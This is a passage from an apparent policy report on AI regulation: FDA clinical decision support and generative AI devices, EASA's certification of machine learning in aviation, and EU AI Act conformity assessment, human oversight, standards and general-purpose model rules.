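The first criterion keeps most radiology software under FDA control, however explainable it is. The fourth concerns explanation, and the FDA recommends several ways to meet it. The maker should describe in plain language how it developed the algorithm, what data it used and how the software performed in clinical studies. The output should give relevant facts about the patient and flag missing inputs. Most of this is transparency, and a doctor could have all of it without knowing how a neural network turned one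 patient's data into a recommendation. But the FDA adds that doctors will find it easier to understand the basis for a recommendation if they can see how the logic applied to the individual patient, which is explainability.

Software that supports urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA also mentions automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion.

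In January 2026 the FDA loosened its policy on software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. Such software used to fall outside the exclusion, but the FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules against it if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A program that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test may qualify, but the FDA still treats it as a regulated device if it predicts trouble within the next 24 hours.

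Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner at the time, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Gonzalez and Newberger, in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), call it unusual that the FDA made such changes without seeking public comment. The law firm Covington, in its summary *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), sees no fundamental shift because many existing policies remain.

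The exclusion has the same weakness as New York's hiring law, because the maker decides whether its product qualifies and doesn't have to tell the FDA. It also depends on what the maker intends doctors to do. The guidance says developers may "in some cases" need to test whether users can review the recommendations, but a busy doctor may accept them without reviewing them. Even when a review is required, the experiment on diagnostic malfunctions described earlier gives little reason to assume that it works.

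### Validation or explanation

If explanations don't protect patients, the exclusion is based on the wrong property. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam made the best-known case against relying on explanations in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). They mainly criticise explanations that a separate method produces after the model has given its output, such as a heat map laid over an X-ray. The map shows which areas influenced the output, but not what in those areas did. If a bright patch covers both lung tissue and the edge of the heart, the doctor has to guess which mattered, and she may well assume that the model relied on the same feature she would have.

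Such explanations only approximate the model's calculation, so a wrong output can come with a sensible-looking map. Ghassemi and colleagues compare AI to drugs such as paracetamol, which doctors prescribe because trials have shown that it works, although nobody fully understands how. They want makers to validate their devices thoroughly in diverse populations, and they see explanation methods mainly as tools for developers and auditors who look for patterns across many cases.

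Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, had agreed in 2019 that after-the-fact explanations are unreliable, but concluded that developers should use models simple enough for people to read when the decisions are high-stakes. A 2015 pneumonia study by Caruana and colleagues shows why this could matter. Models that predicted patients' risk of death had learned to associate asthma with a lower risk, because hospitals had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment kept them alive. If a hospital had used such a model to decide whom to send home, patients with asthma could have died without that treatment.

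Validation on records from more hospitals might well have made this mistake look correct, since other hospitals also treat asthma patients with special care. The researchers caught it because one of their models was readable. A prospective trial could also have revealed it, but patients might have been harmed in the process.

There is also an ethical objection. Amann and colleagues (2020) argue that leaving explainability out of decision support threatens core values of medicine, including patients' ability to make informed choices. A patient can learn from a validation study how often the device is right, but not why it recommends surgery for her.

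Ghassemi and colleagues are right that a heat map can't replace a test, and none of the FDA's three routes depends on whether a device can explain its outputs. But their alternative requires thorough validation, which is publicly documented for only a small share of devices. Rudin's approach is most attractive for risk scores built from a few dozen facts about a patient, where readable models often do about as well as opaque ones. It is harder to apply to image-based devices, which dominate the FDA's list, so demanding better validation seems more promising for them. Researchers can test separately whether explanations help people catch errors.

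### Generative AI

These procedures are poorly suited to generative AI, which produces text or images instead of a fixed score. Sensitivity can be measured for a program that answers yes or no, but a chatbot can answer the same question in many ways, some of them partly right. The FDA had authorised no generative AI device by September 2026, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. Outsiders can't easily confirm this from the FDA's list, because it doesn't yet tag devices that contain large language models. The agency has said only that it will explore ways to do so.

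In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices (FDA, 2026) and asked for comments on risk assessment, testing before sale and monitoring afterwards. The paper sorts devices by how independently they act and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. A program that drafts a leaflet for a doctor to edit would rank low on independence, and one that orders treatment by itself would rank high on both measures. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports this approach in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) but warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay useful tools.

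The FDA received more than 500 comments, with competing advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) reports that the government lets some generative AI devices reach patients first and requires proof of their safety later. That account is second-hand, but if it is accurate, the policy reverses the usual order of approval. Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that AI is among the FDA's priorities for new guidance in the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

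## How European aviation plans to certify machine learning

In the European Union, a new aircraft design, including its onboard software, needs a certificate from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) before it can enter service. EASA wants to certify machine learning under this system too, but its usual way of checking software doesn't work for trained models. In its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023), EASA promises a "human-centric approach" to AI. It gives the details in technical guidance, which it calls concept papers, and in a first set of proposed rules.

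### Why ordinary software certification does not fit

A manufacturer of conventional aviation software writes down what the system has to do, divides this into requirements for each component, and writes code to meet them. In more critical systems, every line of code has to trace back to a requirement, and every requirement needs a test. The manufacturer has to justify or remove any line that traces to no requirement, because it may do something nobody asked for.

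Testing alone would not be enough, because the permitted failure rate is so low. On large aeroplanes, a failure that would destroy the aircraft should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. If a system runs for *n* hours without failing, the upper limit on its failure rate at 95% confidence is about 3/*n*. To demonstrate one in a billion this way, the manufacturer would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Regulators therefore also want evidence of how the manufacturer built the software. That evidence is limited too, because code can meet a bad requirement perfectly. The software on the 737 MAX, for example, depended on a single sensor by design.

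A manufacturer can trace the short program that runs a trained model to requirements, but not the millions of numbers set by training, because no single number corresponds to a requirement. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says a model's behaviour may be hard to describe fully through the "flow-down of requirements" used for conventional systems. Engineers often choose machine learning because the behaviour they want is hard to specify. For example, nobody can write down, pixel by pixel, what a distant aircraft looks like. In its *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems*, the UK CAA also considers the current specifications for small aeroplanes inadequate for machine learning.

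This is also a problem for the argument, made about medical AI, that thorough validation can replace an explanation. A trial with a few thousand patients can show that paracetamol works, but showing that a model fails no more than once in a billion hours would take more testing than is feasible.

### Levels of authority and grades of criticality

EASA sorts AI systems by how much authority they have:

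| Level | What the AI does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision | Has no direct contact with it |
| 1A | Adds to what the person can perceive or know | Decides and acts |
| 1B | Helps the person choose a decision or action | Decides and acts |
| 2A (cooperation) and 2B (collaboration) | Can choose and carry out actions itself | Oversees everything and can override it at any time |
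| 3A | Decides and acts with full authority | Monitors remotely, as a safeguard |
| 3B | Decides and acts with full authority | Is not involved |

In its 2024 concept paper, EASA says that the person remains accountable at Level 2, even if the system made the decision. It expects to have to rethink accountability for Level 3.

The maker's duties depend on the level and also on how bad a failure would be. Aviation engineers give each piece of software a development assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. (These grades set how rigorously the maker has to work, unlike the assurance levels proposed for audits of frontier AI.)

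For now, EASA won't accept machine learning in components graded A or B. For unsupervised learning, where the training data has no labels, it accepts only grade D. It cites limited operating experience and says it doesn't yet have accepted methods for meeting some of the hardest objectives. Makers also can't claim a lower grade for a component inside the AI part of the system, though conventional design sometimes allows this when another component provides a backup.

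The two scales are independent. A model that only estimated and displayed the aircraft's altitude would be at Level 1, but EASA would probably reject it because a wrong altitude in cloud could kill everyone on board.

### Taking one system through the framework

EASA groups the maker's duties into four "building blocks": trustworthiness analysis, AI assurance, human factors and safety risk mitigation. Every application needs a full trustworthiness analysis, and the depth of the other three varies with the application's level and criticality.

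One example is a camera system that looks for other aircraft. Many gliders and light aircraft carry no transponder, so conventional collision-avoidance equipment can't detect them and pilots have to spot them by eye. *CoDANN II*, a joint study by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, analyses a neural network for this job. The numbers below are invented.

In the trustworthiness analysis, the maker first describes the system and its users. A system that only marks aircraft on a display is at Level 1A. One that also recommends a turn is at Level 1B, and one that makes the turn while the pilot can override it is at Level 2. The maker then assesses safety, security and ethics. The ethics assessment follows the European Commission's 2019 guidelines. It covers privacy, unfair bias and the risk that crews lose their skills, according to Waller's slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*.

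The project could stop at the safety assessment, because a missed aircraft could lead to a collision, which suggests grade A or B. The maker might argue for a lower grade because the pilot is still looking out of the window. This argument is reasonable at first, but it gets weaker if pilots come to trust the display and look out less.

The second block, AI assurance, includes what EASA calls learning assurance. The maker has to show, at an adequate level of confidence, that errors in the learning process "have been identified and corrected", and that the model works on new data and in all foreseeable conditions. This starts with defining the operational design domain, the conditions the model has to handle. For the camera system, it might be daylight, at least 5 km of visibility, and aircraft up to 3 km away against sky, forest, sea or snow. The training, validation and test data each have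 to represent these conditions. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade article on the proposed rules, EASA also wants the data to be traceable, checked for quality and labelled where necessary, and the data sets to be independent of each other. For example, the maker shouldn't split pictures of one glider from one afternoon between the training and test sets.

Once the model is trained, the maker has to estimate how well it will do on aircraft it has never seen. EASA's guidance asks for "generalisation bounds", which are upper limits on the error to expect on new data. One simple bound, from Hoeffding's inequality, holds with confidence 1 − δ:

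*true miss rate ≤ observed miss rate + √(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2n)*

Suppose the system is allowed to miss at most 5% of aircraft, and it misses 30 of 1,000 (3%) in a test. At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the bound is 3% + 3.9% = 6.9%, so the system fails. With 10,000 encounters and the same miss rate, the bound is 4.2% and it passes. But the Wilson interval, used earlier for medical devices, has an upper end of about 4.3% for the smaller test, so the system would have passed with 1,000 encounters. Because the choice of method can change the result, the maker and the regulator need to agree on it before anyone sees the test data.

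Both methods assume that encounters are independent and resemble real flights. A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 600 in a minute, but if they all show the same aircraft in the same light, they provide little more evidence than one picture.

The maker then installs the model on the aircraft's computer and has to test it again there, because that computer may store the model's numbers less precisely than the computers used for training. *CoDANN II* also covers combining the network with conventional tracking software, which follows an object from one picture to the next. A network that misses an aircraft in 10% of pictures would miss it in three successive pictures only 0.1% of the time if the misses were independent. They often won't be, because a white glider against snow is as hard to see in the third picture as in the first.

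After approval, the operator has to measure performance, look for deviations and keep records. EASA told Halldale that the model has to learn offline, not in flight, and that updates have to go through a controlled, documented process. This process is similar to the FDA's change control plans.

The third block concerns the crew, including how they catch errors and what they do when the system fails. EASA admits that it may not always be possible to open the "AI black box" far enough to meet every objective in the second and third blocks, so the fourth requires the maker to deal with the remaining risk in some other way. For the camera system, a separate monitor could check whether the current picture resembles the training data and warn the pilot when it doesn't. *CoDANN II* also discusses this kind of monitoring.

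### Explanations for pilots and for investigators

EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how an AI application produces its results, with the right level of detail and at the right time. Timing matters because pilots often have as little time to review a recommendation as doctors in an emergency. EASA therefore requires explanations that pilots can use in the time they have.

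Operational explainability is for the people using the system, such as pilots and air traffic controllers. One purpose EASA lists is to "contribute to anticipating AI behaviour". In the camera system, a display marker showing the other aircraft's direction, its distance and the system's confidence might be enough for a pilot with fifteen seconds to turn, who would have no use for a heat map.

Development and post-operational explainability is for engineers, certifying authorities, maintenance staff and accident investigators, who have more time and need more detail. It is meant partly to "establish causal relationships between the input and the output of the model", which comes close to what AI researchers call interpretability. The heat map may be useful to these users, especially if it shows that the network has been reacting to condensation trails instead of aircraft. Investigators also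 need recordings of the system's inputs and actions, so EASA includes data recording in the assurance block.

Neither kind of explanation guarantees that the crew can do what the design expects of them. In its conference paper, EASA says that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that authorities ask whether the human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations, but it doesn't define what answer would pass. Aviation is better placed than most industries to set that standard, because airlines already train crews in simulators, where a regulator could plant errors as in the hospital test described earlier.

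### What pilots and researchers object to

The European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) set out their position in *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation* in December 2025, during the consultation on EASA's proposed rules. They call "black box" systems, whose decision-making nobody can understand or trace, unsuitable for use on board aircraft, in air traffic control or in maintenance. They want AI certified to the same standard as everything else.

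Taken literally, this would rule out most neural networks, including the one in the camera system. EASA accepts some opacity if a failure would do limited harm and the maker has dealt with the remaining risk. The pilots are right that the label "AI" doesn't justify less scrutiny. But they demand the same standard without specifying what should replace line-by-line tracing, which is the problem EASA is trying to solve.

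They object more strongly to shared authority. They want AI to offer the pilot options, "never a fixed outcome", and to show how it selected them and how confident it is. If a system shares in decisions, they argue, it may be unclear who is liable, and pilots may act to avoid blame instead of doing what is safest. EASA's Level 2 risks this problem because the system can act by itself while the pilot remains accountable, and a pilot who wrongly overrides the AI would have to justify that decision.

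Still, a list of options isn't always the safest thing to give a pilot. Conventional collision-avoidance equipment on airliners gives a single instruction, such as "climb", because the pilot has no time to compare alternatives.

The associations also object to promoting "trust" in AI as a "branding exercise", and say that trust should come from transparency, certification and training. They want pilots to have a collective say over the use of their flight data to train AI, and a share of the data's commercial value. This is partly a labour dispute, but it also affects safety. Pilots consent to flight monitoring on the understanding that the data will be used only for safety, and airlines could lose that cooperation.

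EASA's *Ethics for Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, a survey of aviation professionals, found average comfort, trust and acceptance of 4.4 on a seven-point scale. Two thirds of respondents rejected at least one of eight hypothetical uses of AI. The two-thirds figure overstates opposition to the individual uses, because if each use had put off a random 13% of respondents, about two thirds would have rejected at least one.

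*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026), a paper from the German Aerospace Center, points out that EASA sets objectives for concepts such as the operational design domain but has no regulatory guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting them. EASA also gives little help with translating assumptions about the whole system into requirements for the learning process. In the camera example, the maker would have to work out how many pictures of gliders over snow it needs to cover "daylight, with at least 5 km of visibility". Two competent makers could reach very different numbers, and neither would know in advance which one EASA would accept.

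### The rules in late 2026, and what they leave out

EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It contains general specifications for trustworthy AI that address the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet published its responses in September. A second proposal, which EASA had planned for 2026, is supposed to add the general framework to the rules for each part of aviation. EASA's official plan for the work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, lists 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks to amend, on subjects ranging from pilot licences to ground handling.

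Makers don't have to wait for all of this, because EASA can already apply its 2024 guidance to individual certification projects through special conditions. However, EASA warns that following the guidance doesn't guarantee approval.

The first proposal covers only supervised and unsupervised learning at Levels 1 and 2. It leaves reinforcement learning, knowledge-based AI, hybrid systems and generative AI for later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' reprint of the agency's announcement, *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft of its next concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3, and took comments until 12 August. The draft is still guidance, and rules for such systems will take longer. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told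 Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035 and none at Level 3B until 2050.

Software that helps engineers or inspectors on the ground gets different treatment. EASA's conference paper suggests that an AI tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. Xcert AI, which helps engineers through certification requirements, was one of ten finalists in an EASA competition in September. If engineers use a tool like this to prepare evidence for a safety case, full and independent verification has to involve more than reading the output and finding it plausible.

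For aircraft without a pilot, regulators may face a harder question than certification. Eding Yi, who teaches at the University of Hong Kong, argues in the World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026) that they also have to define the authority under which such aircraft operate. An air taxi might be able to calculate a new route in mid-flight, but someone still has to decide whether it may take that route without permission and who is responsible for the result.

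## Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires a conformity assessment before anyone sells a high-risk AI system in the EU or puts one into service. This requirement resembles an approval regime because a system that fails can't legally go on sale. But for most systems that aren't part of a regulated product, the company that made the system decides whether it has passed.

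No company has had to go through this procedure yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

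### A CV-screening tool on its way to market

If a company has built a program to read CVs and rank applicants, and wants to sell it to employers, the company is the provider under the Act and the employers are deployers.

The company first has to work out whether its tool is high-risk. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a system can be high-risk. It can be a product, or a safety component of one, for which EU product law already requires an outside check. Or it can have one of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement. The list includes software that filters job applications, so it covers the CV tool.

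Annex III systems aren't classed as high-risk if they don't materially influence decisions. A program that only converted CVs into a common format could qualify for this exemption, but a system that profiles people never can, and ranking applicants by their personal data is profiling. An employer therefore can't avoid the Act by giving the system's score and a recruiter's opinion equal weight, as it can to avoid New York's law. A provider that claims the exemption has to document its reasons and register the system in an EU database.

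Other cases are harder to classify. In 2023 the German initiative appliedAI tried to classify 106 business uses of AI under a draft of the Act and couldn't do so for 40% of them. The Commission has since published draft guidelines on classification, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

The CV tool then has to meet seven requirements:

| Article | Requirement | What it could mean for the CV tool |
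|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | Find out whether the tool marks people down for career breaks, and fix it |
| 10 | Data governance | Check past hiring data for gaps and bias |
| 11 | Technical documentation | Keep a file on the design, data, tests and limits |
| 12 | Record-keeping | Log the tool's operation automatically |
| 13 | Transparency | Give employers usable instructions |
| 14 | Human oversight | Let recruiters understand and overrule the ranking |
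| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Resist CVs with hidden text written to trick the tool |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) turns these articles into questions, such as whether a risk management system is in place. Deciding what counts as a good enough answer is harder. For example, Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but doesn't specify how many good applicants a tool may wrongly reject.

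To test for bias, the company may need data on applicants' ethnicity or disabilities, which EU law normally protects strictly. The Omnibus confirms that providers may use such data to find and correct bias if other data isn't enough, but they must restrict access to it and delete it afterwards. New York's auditors, by contrast, have to leave out everyone whose race or sex is missing from the records.

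The company also needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures for work such as design, testing, data handling and incident reporting. Its own staff then carry out the assessment under Annex VI. They verify that the quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examine the technical documentation to judge whether the tool meets Articles 9 to 15, and check that the development process and monitoring plans match the documentation.

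If they are satisfied, the company signs an EU declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark (which can be digital), registers the tool in the EU database and starts selling. It must keep the documentation for ten years, but nobody outside the company has to read it before the first sale.

After that, the company has to collect information on how the tool performs when employers use it. It must report serious incidents, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, to a national market surveillance authority, normally within 15 days. The authority can demand the documentation, order a correction or take the tool off the market. Fines go up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

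### Which systems need an outside assessor

The European Commission's *Article 43*, a page of its online edition of the Act, sets out two routes. One is internal control, which the CV company used. The other involves a notified body. With the changes made by the Omnibus, the position is:

| System | Route |
|---|---|
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications | The provider chooses |
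| Biometrics in other cases | Notified body |
| All other Annex III uses, including hiring, education and credit scoring | Internal control |
| AI in medical devices, toys, lifts and similar products | The procedure in the product's own law, with the AI requirements added |
| AI in cars, aircraft and machinery | Rules for each sector, which have to take up the AI requirements |

For biometric systems that the police or immigration authorities will use, a market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

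Notified bodies get more access than New York's auditors, but in stages. According to the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body starts with the quality management system and the technical documentation. Where relevant, it gets full access to the training, validation and test data. It can ask for more evidence or tests, and it must run its own tests if the provider's don't satisfy it. It can examine the trained model, including its parameters, only if all other reasonable means have failed.

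The notified body then issues a certificate or refuses one with detailed reasons. If the training data was the problem, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again. A provider can't apply to two bodies at once, and bodies have to tell each other about refusals, which makes it harder for providers to look for a more lenient one. A certificate for an Annex III system lasts up to four years, and the body carries out periodic audits during that time.

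Lawmakers could have required outside assessment for hiring software too. According to the Act's preamble, it should be limited "at least in an initial phase" because certifiers' experience is in product safety and these systems pose different risks. The Commission can extend outside assessment to other Annex III uses later, but has to consider how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have the capacity. For now the EU isn't preparing for an extension. The Omnibus lists codes for the kinds of AI that a notified body may assess, and the only Annex III codes are for biometrics.

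For AI in products, the Act bases its risk classification on older product laws. Jacobs and colleagues, who work for Germany's accreditation body, argue that this classification doesn't adequately consider risks specific to AI. If the law on a product doesn't require an outside check of its conventional hazards, AI inside it doesn't make the product high-risk by this route, however unpredictable the AI is. The Omnibus confirms that a manufacturer doesn't have to use a notified body just because its product contains high-risk AI. If the product's own law lets the manufacturer self-assess by following harmonised standards, the manufacturer can keep doing so, provided it also applies standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

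### When a change requires a new assessment

A system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose.

Suppose the CV tool keeps learning from employers' decisions, and the company's documentation describes how the ranking may shift and within what limits. Changes within those limits need no new assessment. The company would probably need a new one if it replaced the language model that reads the CVs and hadn't planned for that change, or if it sold the tool for choosing which employees to dismiss.

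This resembles the FDA's change control plans, but an FDA reviewer has to authorise such a plan, while the CV company writes and accepts its own. A provider on the notified-body route has less freedom, because it has to report any change that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether to require a new assessment or add a supplement to the certificate.

An employer that substantially modifies the tool becomes its provider and takes over the provider's duties. Under the Omnibus, the original provider must then supply documentation, information on known failure modes and technical access.

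### What employers and applicants can find out

The instructions that come with the tool are mostly a transparency measure. The European Commission's *Article 13* lists their contents, including the tool's purpose, its tested accuracy, what could reduce that accuracy, foreseeable risks and the measures for human oversight. It requires results for particular groups of people only "when appropriate".

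The Act's requirements on explainability are weaker. The tool must be transparent enough for employers to interpret its output, but its instructions have to cover its ability to explain that output only "where applicable", so a tool that can't explain individual rankings doesn't automatically fail the assessment. The Act also doesn't require interpretability as researchers use the term.

A rejected job applicant has a separate right to an explanation from the employer. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies if the decision is based on the output of an Annex III system, has legal or similarly significant effects, and is one the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. AI in critical infrastructure is exempt.

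An employer might tell a rejected applicant that its AI tool ranked her 212th of 300, that a recruiter read the top 50 CVs, and that she lacked sales experience. This covers the system's role and the main element of the decision, but not what in her CV led to that rank. In *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC calls for explanations that let people challenge a decision effectively, and she would probably need that missing detail to do so.

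According to an article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the Act will probably have limited practical effect because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already provides a similar right. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. However, the GDPR's rules on automated decisions mainly concern decisions made without meaningful human involvement, while Article 86 also covers decisions made by a person using an AI system's output, such as a recruiter who relies on a ranking.

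The right applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. The Omnibus did not postpone that date, but it did postpone the rules that define high-risk systems and the provider's duty to give employers instructions. An applicant who invokes Article 86 before December 2027 may therefore have to argue about whether any system is legally high-risk yet, and the employer may not have the information to answer her.

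### Does human oversight work as the law assumes?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret and overrule its output, stop it, and "remain aware" of automation bias. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

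Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that making providers responsible for awareness of automation bias doesn't adequately address its causes, which include the system's design and the setting in which people use it. A recruiter with one afternoon to review 300 CVs may understand automation bias and still accept the system's ranking. Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt that a duty about awareness would be easy to enforce, and ask whether the law should regulate the bias itself.

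Experiments support their doubts. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose between job applicants using simulated AI recommendations. With unbiased recommendations or none, people chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one racial group, people followed that preference up to 90% of the time. The participants weren't professional recruiters and nobody's job was at stake, so the figure could be lower in a real company, or higher where recruiters are in a hurry.

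Expertise gives people some protection against an AI system's mistakes, but not enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct only 20% of the time and the most experienced 45%. This matches the earlier finding that physicians struggle to detect malfunctions in diagnostic software.

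For systems that identify people at a distance, such as face recognition, Article 14 requires two competent people to verify each match separately before anyone acts on it, although the law may waive this for police and border authorities. The second check may add little, because a false match that looks convincing to one person will often look convincing to the other.

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He worries that the policies make flawed tools look acceptable and shift the blame to the person overseeing them. He would instead require an institution to show that its proposed oversight works before it adopts an algorithm. The Act allows for this, since Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system. An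 assessor could reasonably reject a stop button and a warning about automation bias as proof, and ask how many planted errors recruiters caught. But the CV company does its own assessment and has little reason to ask for that evidence.

### Standards, and why an ISO certificate isn't enough

Harmonised standards are meant to turn the Act's general requirements into methods a company can follow. The European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* explains that, under the Act, a system that meets such a standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. This presumption applies only once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal.

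The standards were due in August 2025, but Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, reported that they had slipped to 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the European standards bodies decided in October 2025 to skip the formal vote on a draft if the earlier consultation goes well, and to leave any comments for the next version. The law firm CMS reports that several members of the responsible committee warned that the faster process could undermine consensus.

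CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the first standard, on quality management, which came out in July 2026. The standard has counted as harmonised since 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The CV company can now use it to show that its procedures meet Article 17, on quality management, but not that the tool is accurate or that recruiters can oversee it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, standards on risk management, data quality and human oversight are still in development.

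Many AI companies advertise a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard on managing AI within an organisation. The certificate doesn't show conformity with the Act, because it covers the organisation's management system, and a certified company could still sell a CV tool that fails Article 15. The standard also lets an organisation set its own objectives for AI, whereas the Act sets them to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. Without a reference in the Official Journal, ISO/IEC 42001 gives no presumption of conformity even for Article 17. A certified company still has to do the Act's conformity assessment, though it can reuse much of the paperwork.

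If the missing standards aren't ready by December 2027 and the Commission hasn't issued common specifications instead, makers of biometric systems have to go to a notified body. The CV company would still use internal control, but it would have to decide what "appropriate" accuracy means without a standard or an outside assessor.

Under the Omnibus, a system that is lawfully on the market before the start date doesn't have to comply until its design changes significantly. A company that sells its first copy in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same design without a conformity assessment. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

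### General-purpose models

General-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots, have separate rules that don't require a conformity assessment or a CE mark. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of these models have to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

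A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives the details. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Developers can rely on the code to show that they meet their obligations, although, as the Omnibus notes, following it doesn't create a presumption of conformity. A company that doesn't sign has to show compliance in some other way.

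Developers that sign the safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent outside evaluators assess the model for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model for the risk in question, or if the developer searched early and found nobody qualified, for instance after a public call open for 20 business days. In the second case, the developer has to allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

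Both exceptions have a sensible purpose. It would be wasteful to repeat a long biological weapons test for a slightly smaller version of a model, and few organisations can do such tests at all. But the developer itself compares the model with the earlier one, chooses the evaluators and decides what level of risk is acceptable. After release, the code requires the developer to give outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards, again with an exception for similarly safe models. This is better access than most of the auditors described so far get, though a bad result doesn't by itself stop a release.

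The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can evaluate a model itself if the developer's information isn't enough to judge compliance. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can then require changes, restrict the model or take it off the market, and can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has had these enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026, so they are largely untested.

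The Omnibus also puts the AI Office in charge of many AI systems built on a model from the same developer. If a large AI developer sold a CV tool based on its own model, the AI Office rather than a national authority would supervise the tool. Its officials could inspect the developer's premises, order access to the system and bring in independent auditors. When a system under the Office's supervision needs an outside assessment, the notified body acts on the Commission's behalf, and the Commission can withdraw the task if the body does it badly. The provider still pays the notified body, but the body has more reason to worry about the Commission's opinion than the provider's.

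### Too weak or too costly?

Self-assessment creates a conflict of interest, since a company that fails its own tool loses the sale. New York's experience with hiring audits shows what companies may do when they apply a law to themselves and expect little enforcement. The EU is less open than New York in one respect, because New York employers have to publish the audit's ratios, while the CV company's technical documentation stays private.

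Defenders of self-assessment can reply that the company signs a legal declaration, risks a large fine and must keep evidence that an authority can demand years later. Outside assessors can fail too. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with industrial silicone for years while TÜV Rheinland, a notified body, certified its quality system after visits announced in advance. Annex VII of the AI Act provides for periodic audits but doesn't require surprise visits. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the Act for relying on private bodies that have contracts with the companies they assess.

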